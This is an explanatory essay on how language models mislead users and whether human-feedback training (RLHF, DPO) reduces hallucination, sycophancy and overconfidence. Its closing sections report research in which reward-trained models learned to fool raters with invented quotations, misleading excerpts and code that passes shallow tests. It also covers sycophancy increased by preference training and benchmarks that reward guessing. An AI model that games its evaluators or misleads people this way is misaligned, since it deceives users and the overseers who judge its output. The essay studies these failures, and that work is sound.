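# Epistemic Risks of Large Language Models and Whether Human Feedback Reduces Them

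## Epistemic risks and how human feedback enters a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look things up, get advice and summarise documents they have no time to read. As a result, people come to believe some of what the models write. Epistemic (knowledge-related) risk is the risk that using a model leaves people with false, unjustified, overconfident or needlessly uniform beliefs.

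*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader view, covering risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. It names three mechanisms of decline: persuasion and manipulation, delegating thinking to machines, and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems both draw on.

Human feedback is a standard tool against bad answers. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and use them to train, select or correct the model. Some judgements come from raters the developers recruit, and others from users of finished products. Whether this feedback reduces epistemic risk depends on what raters and users reward.

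### The kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is a false statement. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. *New sources of inaccuracy?* recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with its search results, repeated as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. That error does little damage, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) cites a more harmful one, in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger asking about discounts that he could apply for the money back after flying.

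Misplaced confidence is a separate problem, because a guess does more harm when it looks like knowledge. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, reproduce a biography of one of them that ChatGPT generated in August 2023. The birthplace was wrong, probably because the right one was not public when OpenAI trained the model, but ChatGPT gave one anyway.

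Another risk is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake. If someone adds up a household bill incorrectly and insists on the result, the chatbot may apologize and repeat the wrong total. An answer can also mislead without containing anything false. A person who asks whether a supplement helps with sleep may get an accurate account of two small trials that found a benefit, and no mention of the large one that found none. With persuasion, the problem is how the belief forms. An undecided voter who asks about a local referendum may be convinced by twenty claims, far too many to check.

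Loss of diversity shows up only across many users. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe a Khan Academy tutoring chatbot that presented the green light in *The Great Gatsby* as having one settled meaning, a yearning for the past and for Daisy. The reading is respectable, but the worry is that a generation of pupils will all receive it and never interpret the symbol themselves. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) extends the point to methods, since heavy reliance on similar systems could favour certain ways of gathering information and weighing evidence over others.

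Users notice some of these problems. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. They used a language model to sort the complaints, and it was 87% accurate on a sample of 200 that the researchers had coded by hand. The most common complaints were about failures of validity and reliability, which include made-up facts, though complaints can't cover errors that nobody noticed.

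### Why fluent answers are hard to check

The style of a human source is often a clue to its quality. A muddled letter or a hesitant witness, for example, raises doubts. Language models remove most of that clue, because their prose sounds equally assured when the content is wrong. Wachter and colleagues add that generating an answer takes little time or effort, while finding its errors takes independent expertise, time and the willingness to use both. People mostly ask about things they do not already know, so the typical reader is poorly equipped to check the answer.

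*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which linguistic plausibility takes the place of evaluating a claim. The paper also holds that language models have no internal means of forming or revising beliefs. That thesis is much more contentious, and readers could mistake plausibility for evaluation even if it were false. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that people may treat another person's answer as material for their own thinking, but a model's polished paragraph as *the* answer. A court or medical body that settles a disputed question also leaves a record of its reasons and someone to appeal to, which a chatbot reply usually lacks.

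Wachter and colleagues give the fullest account of the resulting harm in their work on "careless speech." They argue that subtle untruths that only an expert would spot pose a greater epistemic danger than spectacular hallucinations. Careless speech is text that answers a factual prompt, that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of several defects. It may contain errors or inventions, draw on only one of several schools of thought, omit vital context while being strictly correct, or give no sign of uncertainty. It may also lack references, cite texts that do not support its claims, or summarize real documents inaccurately.

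Language models immediately harm the people they misinform. They also cause a slower, collective harm because they favour what appears often in their training text, so majority accounts of history or science crowd out minority ones. Their output then goes back onto the web and into the training text of later models.

Taken literally, the definition is so broad that it covers even the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" if no reference is given. Wachter and colleagues also accept that observers can reasonably disagree about particular cases and that the harms are hard to measure, so their ranking of subtle errors as more serious than blatant ones rests on argument rather than data. The list of defects is still useful because it includes failures that a true-or-false test would miss.

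Wachter and colleagues distinguish careless speech from "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that aims at an effect and is indifferent to truth. They think "bullshit" would describe the output of a model trained to predict text and not constrained afterwards. Today's developers do push models towards truth, among other goals, partly through human feedback. But raters also like assertive answers and answers that match what they already think, and Wachter and colleagues conclude that feedback favours rhetoric over truth. Testing this empirical claim requires some knowledge of how the training works.

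### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They take a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. The resulting base model reproduces the patterns in its text indiscriminately, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, and those patterns include misinformation. If people often write down an error, the model learns to give that error high probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers may want a model to represent a misconception that half of all people hold, but they do not want the model to assert it in half of its answers.

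InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3, is the classic example of the later steps. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as raters. The raters first wrote example answers. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts, in a step called supervised fine-tuning.

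Next came comparisons, which are often easier to collect than well-written examples. Raters ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs: four answers yield six comparisons, nine yield thirty-six. The team gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952:

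P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. So if 73 raters in 100 prefer A, the reward model should score A about one point above B. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

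Predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change none of them. The comparisons therefore don't establish what score is good enough, and when both answers in a pair are false, raters still choose one. The single score must also reflect everything raters care about, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says these qualities include helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

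In the last step the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, although at this point the humans have left the room. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels on them. Without a restraint, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well and that no rater ever saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

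objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities depart from those of the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty for it. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model to the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, so that the model does not collapse into a single high-scoring reply.

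Under this objective, the ideal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and have a reward gap of 1, meaning that 73% of raters prefer the first. If β is 1, the model produces the first answer 2.7 times as often as the second, which matches the 73 to 27 split among raters. If β is 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to one, so the model almost never produces the answer that 27% of raters prefer. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the example illustrates optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection pushes a model towards high-reward answers.

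Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. DPO has the same objective and learns from the same comparisons, so raters' mistakes can still enter the model.

Developers rarely go through the RLHF sequence only once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the preference data and reward models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers now often leave out preference tuning when they train models for reasoning and agent tasks whose results a program can check. Human preferences therefore probably matter most for tasks that a program can't check, which make up a large share of what people ask chatbots to do.

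### Truth, approval, reward and belief

Suppose a rater had to choose between the Air Canada answer and a duller reply that referred the passenger to the airline's staff. Company policy determined whether the refund existed. To a rater without the policy to hand, the first answer would look clear and useful, and the second unhelpful. A reward model would then have to predict the rater's choice from the text. Nobody involved in the rating would see what the passenger later believed and paid for.

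The truth of an answer, a rater's opinion of it, the reward model's prediction and the user's later belief are different things, and improving one does not necessarily improve the others.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, class the gap between what is good and what people rate well as a fundamental problem with RLHF, meaning that overcoming it would take a different method. The reward model learns from human approval and not from any record of what is good, so training can favour answers that people rate well but that aren't good. When InstructGPT was asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, for example, it gave a long reply about how nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had asked raters to reward epistemic humility.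 Raters may therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model learned that preference, though they did not test this explanation. They also had raters put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

There is a measurable gap between approval and reward. InstructGPT-style reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other raters 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so much of the models' error probably reflects disagreement between people, which no single score can reproduce. This disagreement is mostly missing from the training data because the team saved money by having only one rater label most comparisons.

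The difference between raters and users is harder to measure. InstructGPT's raters had not written the prompts and could not see the circumstances in which someone would read the answers. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, which shows that training produced answers they liked better, but not what a user would believe after reading them. Measuring that requires an experiment that records people's beliefs or decisions before and after they use the model.

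### Real and simulated feedback

Some research on preference training involves no human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studies OLMo 3, a language model whose preference data come from other models. In 125,000 of the pairs, a large model's answer is labeled as preferred and a much smaller model's answer as rejected. In others, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the preferred answer. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO on these data. This is worrying evidence about preference training, but the increase did not come directly from human raters favoring agreement.

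Simulated raters are useful because a researcher can fix the right answer in advance, set how often the rater misses an error, and repeat the experiment thousands of times at little cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a drawback, which is that feedback from an AI judge may carry over the judge's biases. Experiments with simulated raters can show how a given pattern of judgement affects training, but only data from people can show whether they judge that way. Likewise, only data from users can show whether automatic scores match their actual satisfaction or beliefs.

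## Factual errors and how far feedback removes them

Some of a language model's false statements repeat errors in its training text. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would make things up even if that text contained no errors. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

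### Why a model trained on true text still errs

The proof compares writing a valid statement with recognising one. The recognition task is to sort a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives every statement a probability. Statements with a probability above a cut-off count as valid and the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at one divided by the number of possible errors, which for one person's birthday is 1/364.

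Every sorting mistake implies errors in the model's own writing. If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above the cut-off, so it will sometimes write it. If the sorter rejects true statements, the model gives each of them very little probability. Yet a well-trained model puts about as much probability below the cut-off as the training text does, and the true statements down there can hold only a little of it. The rest must sit on false ones. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives

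error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the pile. The second term is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong, as with dates. A sorter that does no better than a coin toss is wrong half the time, so for dates the formula gives an error rate close to 100%. That is about right for a birthday the model has no information on, since a random date is wrong 364 times in 365.

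The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Training on text prediction keeps δ small, because a model that gave these statements too much total probability could improve its predictions by scaling down their probabilities.

A base model makes errors wherever valid statements are hard to tell from invalid ones. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns. But birthdays follow no pattern, so memorising a thousand of them doesn't help anyone guess the next. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, but a less famous person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all.

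Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing from the training text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records every bird seen in a wood, and a fifth of the entries are species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird is a species not yet recorded is then also about a fifth. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the text. A base model can only guess at those, so its expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%.

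The exact theorem subtracts some small corrections. With a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum rate is about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some training method gets close to this minimum for facts of this kind. They expect the rate to be higher with real training text, which contains errors and states the same fact in many ways.

Missing facts are only one source of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt and the correct answer is 1. Models can also repeat popular misconceptions, even though their training text usually contains both the myth and the correction.

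Human feedback affects myths and missing facts differently. Raters who mark down a myth push the model towards a correction it has already absorbed. They can't supply millions of missing birthdays, so for those they can at most teach the model to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

A model can also avoid the errors in the proof by abstaining. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim that it is inevitable for every language model. They list all possible models and all possible questions. They then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second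 model's answer to the second, and so on, so that every model gets at least one question wrong.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mohsin and colleagues count any output that differs from the constructed truth as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Their proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that a model must assert falsehoods when it could decline. It also gives no estimate of how often models would fail on real questions.

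### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, for the fact that finished chatbots still guess when they could abstain. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts.

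In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can each answer 70 correctly without guessing. On the other 30, the first model abstains and the second guesses, getting 6 right. The second model gives users 24 false answers, but the usual scoring gives it 76 points and the first model 70, so a developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, tied to a confidence threshold t that the question states openly. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

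p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. So answering pays only when the model is more confident than the threshold. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and at t = 0.9 it is 9. With a penalty of 3, the guesser in the example drops from 76 points to 4, and the honest model keeps its 70.

Earlier researchers had penalised wrong answers, but mostly in specialised hallucination tests and without telling the model the size of the penalty. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best if it is large and a bold model scores best if it is small. When the question states the penalty, the same model can score best at every penalty level by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues also want the stated penalty added to the mainstream benchmarks that developers advertise, because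 another hallucination test would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

The arithmetic is correct, but the paper does not measure how strongly benchmark scores affect how developers train models. The scheme also penalizes all mistakes equally, as its inventors acknowledge, so a wrong birthday is penalized as much as a wrong dose of medicine. Benchmarks are also only one influence on a model, since a human rater can prefer an honest abstention to a false answer, provided that the rater notices the falsehood.

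### Early evidence that feedback helps

The best-known early evidence comes from InstructGPT in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions where common misconceptions make a false answer tempting. One question is whether more people are alive today than have died in the past. InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3.

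"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also reports results on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document the user supplies, where the answer should contain only information from the source. GPT-3 made things up in 41% of these cases and InstructGPT in 21%. Although the rate fell by about half, it was still high for anyone relying on the summaries.

In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning reduced one kind of factual error but brought back some of another that supervised fine-tuning had reduced, according to results in OpenAI's announcement that pool models of different sizes. On TruthfulQA, supervised fine-tuning left the score slightly below GPT-3's, and reinforcement learning then roughly doubled it. On closed-domain tasks, supervised fine-tuning cut the rate of invented information from 41% to about 8%, but reinforcement learning raised it to about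 17%. Perhaps raters comparing two summaries liked extra detail and did not always check it against the source.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) has a cleaner before-and-after comparison. On TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT at the time, but after RLHF it scored much higher than GPT-3.5. Most of the gain on this test therefore came from the later training, which also damaged the model's calibration. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, but the two finished models differ in much more than their feedback.

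OpenAI also used feedback to reduce factual errors in GPT-4. It collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and had raters label new comparisons based on them. For closed-domain errors, it relied largely on GPT-4 itself, which listed the made-up claims in its own answers and rewrote the answers without them. OpenAI then used the pairs of original and rewritten answers to train the reward model. So even in 2023, some of the apparent effect of human feedback came from automatic checking.

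### When preference training lowered accuracy

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) got the opposite result. They trained four small open models on about 100,000 comparisons from a public dataset. Three were Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the fourth was a Llama model with 7 billion. Anthropic had released the dataset to make assistants helpful and harmless in general, not specifically to make them factually accurate.

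Li and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on the preferred answer from each pair. They then trained one version of each model with reinforcement learning and another with direct preference optimisation. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in every case, by 25% on average, and most of the drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

The paper doesn't specify whether the 25% drop is in percentage points or relative to the original score. A relative drop is more likely, because the paper reports its other changes that way and elsewhere describes the loss of truthfulness as slight. If so, a model that had answered 40 of 100 questions correctly would now answer 30. Guessing randomly among four or five options would get 20 to 25 right.

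The choice of data probably explains much of the conflict with InstructGPT. InstructGPT's supervised step used answers that hired raters had written carefully. Li and colleagues' models imitated answers that another language model had generated. Each answer only had to be better than one alternative to count as preferred, so it could still be false. The training did improve the models on the dataset's own subject. They failed to recognise 57% of morally wrong actions in a set of short scenarios before training and about 39% afterwards.

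Training a model to imitate example answers can also cause factual errors when those answers contain facts that are new to the model. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to assert things it has no basis for.

The format of the test matters just as much. Ouyang and colleagues had people judge answers that the models wrote themselves. Under TruthfulQA's rules for written answers, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, though not as informative. When the prompt told InstructGPT to say this if it was unsure, it tended to do so, whereas GPT-3 more often stated something false. Li and colleagues used the multiple-choice version, in which the model has to repeat the correct option and can't abstain. Feedback that makes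 a model more cautious will therefore raise its score on written answers but not on multiple choice.

A small model's multiple-choice score also depends on how well it handles the format. In a sample reply that Li and colleagues print, the model gives the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one, so it is hard to tell which option the model chose. Before any training, the smallest Pythia model repeated one of the options only 92% of the time. Trouble with the format can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though, because the Llama model managed the format every time and its accuracy fell too.

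The baselines also differed. A base model such as GPT-3 is poor at answering questions in its own words, because it may continue the text in the style of whatever the question resembles, including myths. This leaves plenty of room for improvement when it is trained to behave like an assistant. A base model that only has to pick from a list is less handicapped at the start, so training has more room to lower its score.

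Model size may also matter. The smallest version of InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, which fits Li and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues expect the same trend in larger models, but GPT-4's large gain after RLHF counts against that. Because the experiments differed in data, format, baseline and size, their results can't be used to work out how much each factor contributed. They do show that training on human preferences doesn't always make a model more truthful.

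### Error rates in 2026

Developers now publish hallucination rates for their own models, in varying detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a rate of 4.2% on an internal benchmark, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's rate had gone from 4.2% to 2% within hours and then back to 4.2%. Sol's had gone from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the run. Astra's rate was seven or eight points lower than Sol's in both versions, so the improvement over Sol looks solid on this test, but the absolute rate looks less reliable because a few points of noise is about as large as the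 rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra barely describes the benchmark and omits even the number of questions.

Independent testing is easier to interpret. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the AA-Omniscience benchmark. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A model's net score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, and abstentions count as zero. This is the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend, with the confidence threshold set at 50%.

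The questions are deliberately hard, so the error rates are far higher than users would see with everyday questions. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. About a year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with a net score of 67, on a revised set without the questions that had become too easy. The model answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly (79 minus 67) and abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 9%.

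The site also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, not among all responses. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%. If such a model answered 60% of the questions correctly, it would be wrong on 4% of the other 40%, or fewer than 2 questions in 100. The published scores imply a rate of somewhat more than half for Fable 5.2, so even the most accurate model on the board guesses wrongly on most of the questions it can't answer.

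A low error rate alone is little evidence that a model is useful for looking up facts. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, although it is too small to have stored many facts. A model can avoid misleading people by declining to answer nearly every question, but it is then almost useless as a reference.

Anthropic's models have had this profile for some time. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 moved further in that direction. On factual questions without access to sources, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the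 statistical error.

Whether that is progress depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. More correct answers may be worth a few more wrong ones to someone who checks every answer anyway, but the older model was arguably safer for someone who doesn't. The two models score about equally with a threshold of 50%, and a threshold of 90% would favour the one that abstains more.

### What else changed

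All of these figures compare finished products, which differ in more than human feedback. Larger models trained on more text store more facts. When xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in November 2025, Artificial Analysis suggested that its size and the computing power used to pretrain it might be the reason.

On the original version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a net score of 43, with 67% of answers correct. This implies that 24% were wrong and 9% were abstentions or partial answers. Fable 5.2's results on the revised version imply 12% wrong and 9% abstentions or partial answers. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but the share of wrong answers halved while the share of abstentions hardly changed. This suggests that the newer model improved by getting more answers right rather than by admitting ignorance more often.

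A chatbot that can look up a birthday can get it right even if the date rarely appeared in its training text, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which access to documents reduced hallucination. But search sometimes finds nothing conclusive, and developers who select models on tests that reward guessing still favor models that guess in those cases.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, fix a different set of errors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company as DeepSeek-V3, spells out D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K letter by letter and correctly counts one D. Assuming that the two models had similar training text, Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is better suited to the task. Writing out steps does not help with a stranger's birthday, because reasoning cannot produce a date that was not in the training text.

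The last change is to base the preferences on automatic fact-checking. A program can split an answer into separate claims, look each one up in a reference source, and score the answer by the share that the source supports. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tried this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They ranked pairs of answers by factual accuracy and used the rankings to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with direct preference optimisation. Their model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions than Llama 2's official chat version, which Meta had trained with human feedback.

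That model was about as large as the biggest ones Li and colleagues used, and the training method was one of the two they tried. Preference training can evidently make small models more accurate when the preferences track accuracy, so the losses Li and colleagues found probably came more from their data than from the method.

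## Errors that convince the people giving feedback

Preferences track accuracy only if the people who give them notice errors and give them enough weight in a single overall judgement.

### What a single score captures

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines which faults lower a text's overall score. The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, checked the texts for ten kinds of fault, including repetition, factual errors and refusal of a reasonable request. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important.

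Refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and so did misstatements of material in the prompt, such as a summary that changes what an article reported. A reward model trained on these scores would learn to penalize factual errors less than refusals. Kalai and colleagues found a similar incentive in benchmarks, although refusing a reasonable request isn't quite the same as admitting ignorance.

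The crowdworkers also had trouble judging factual accuracy separately from other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed some texts under the wrong prompt. This made the texts less relevant but no less accurate, yet the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of an answer, which then affects their other judgements.

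In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, expressing uncertainty. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of fault to estimate the true number of errors. Crowdworkers generally underestimated the number of factual errors, by more in assertive texts and by less in cautious ones. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without any instruction about tone, but the researchers found that they contained fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

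Assertive texts also got higher overall scores. The correlation between assertiveness and perceived quality was 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This doesn't establish that assertiveness raised the scores, since a good answer may simply come across as assertive. The people who set the benchmark for true errors were also testing the hypothesis, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Still, the evidence that assertive wording hides errors is stronger than the correlation, because the experimenters controlled the tone.

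Hosking and colleagues also observed that the chat version of Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. They rightly call this preliminary, since the comparison rests on one model.

### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

The greater danger from raters' mistakes is that training steers a model towards the particular errors they miss, whereas errors missed at random would mostly add noise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this steering happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge the same models before and after reinforcement learning.

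In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages several thousand words long. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The team trained two versions of the model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from about 8,500 human judgements of such arguments, collected in an earlier experiment. The other had learned from about 38,700 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one.

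In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote Python solutions to programming problems. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check code. Raters in a pilot study had written two or three simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest benchmark tests for its problem. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

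The team hired 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to the questions, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes for each answer to a question and could see the passage. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Raters were paid more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

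Correctness barely changed with training, but the raters' verdicts did:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

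With the first reward, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the questions can't explain the rise. Between 71% and 90% of raters did worse on the trained model, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible raters can't explain it either. Raters also tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on questions from both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

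### How the wrong answers got through

The raters' written comments give some idea of what had changed. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was often irrelevant or made no sense. In one case the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Elsewhere it picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which is hard to catch even with the text at hand.

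The arguments also became more consistent after training. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which exposed the error, while the trained model defended the same answer throughout. Its reasoning about cause and effect still contained fallacies, but they were less obvious.

In the programming task, a wrong program from the untrained model typically failed the rater's first test, while a wrong program from the trained model could pass every test the rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on testing, and the reward had trained the model to pass simple tests.

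None of this requires an intention to deceive, only that a wrong answer with a convincing argument scored better than a clumsy one.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the models for correctness. The models then gave more correct answers, and raters' acceptance of wrong ones rose far less than under the flawed rewards. On the questions, approval hardly changed because this reward did not depend on the explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. So the persuasive errors came from the flawed rewards, not from reinforcement learning in general.

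### How far the result carries over

The models were small even for 2024. A more capable model can earn approval by being right more often, so it has less to gain in training from arguing its mistakes better. But its mistakes will also be on harder questions, where raters are worse at spotting errors.

The question-answering setup may also have left the model little else to improve. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and answer options as input, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model was arguing about a text it hadn't seen, and the reward model couldn't check quotations. It may not be complete, since the paper also describes the model selecting fragments of the passage. The model had also started out by imitating arguments from an earlier study of debate, so it argued for its answers from the start, which most chatbots don't do.

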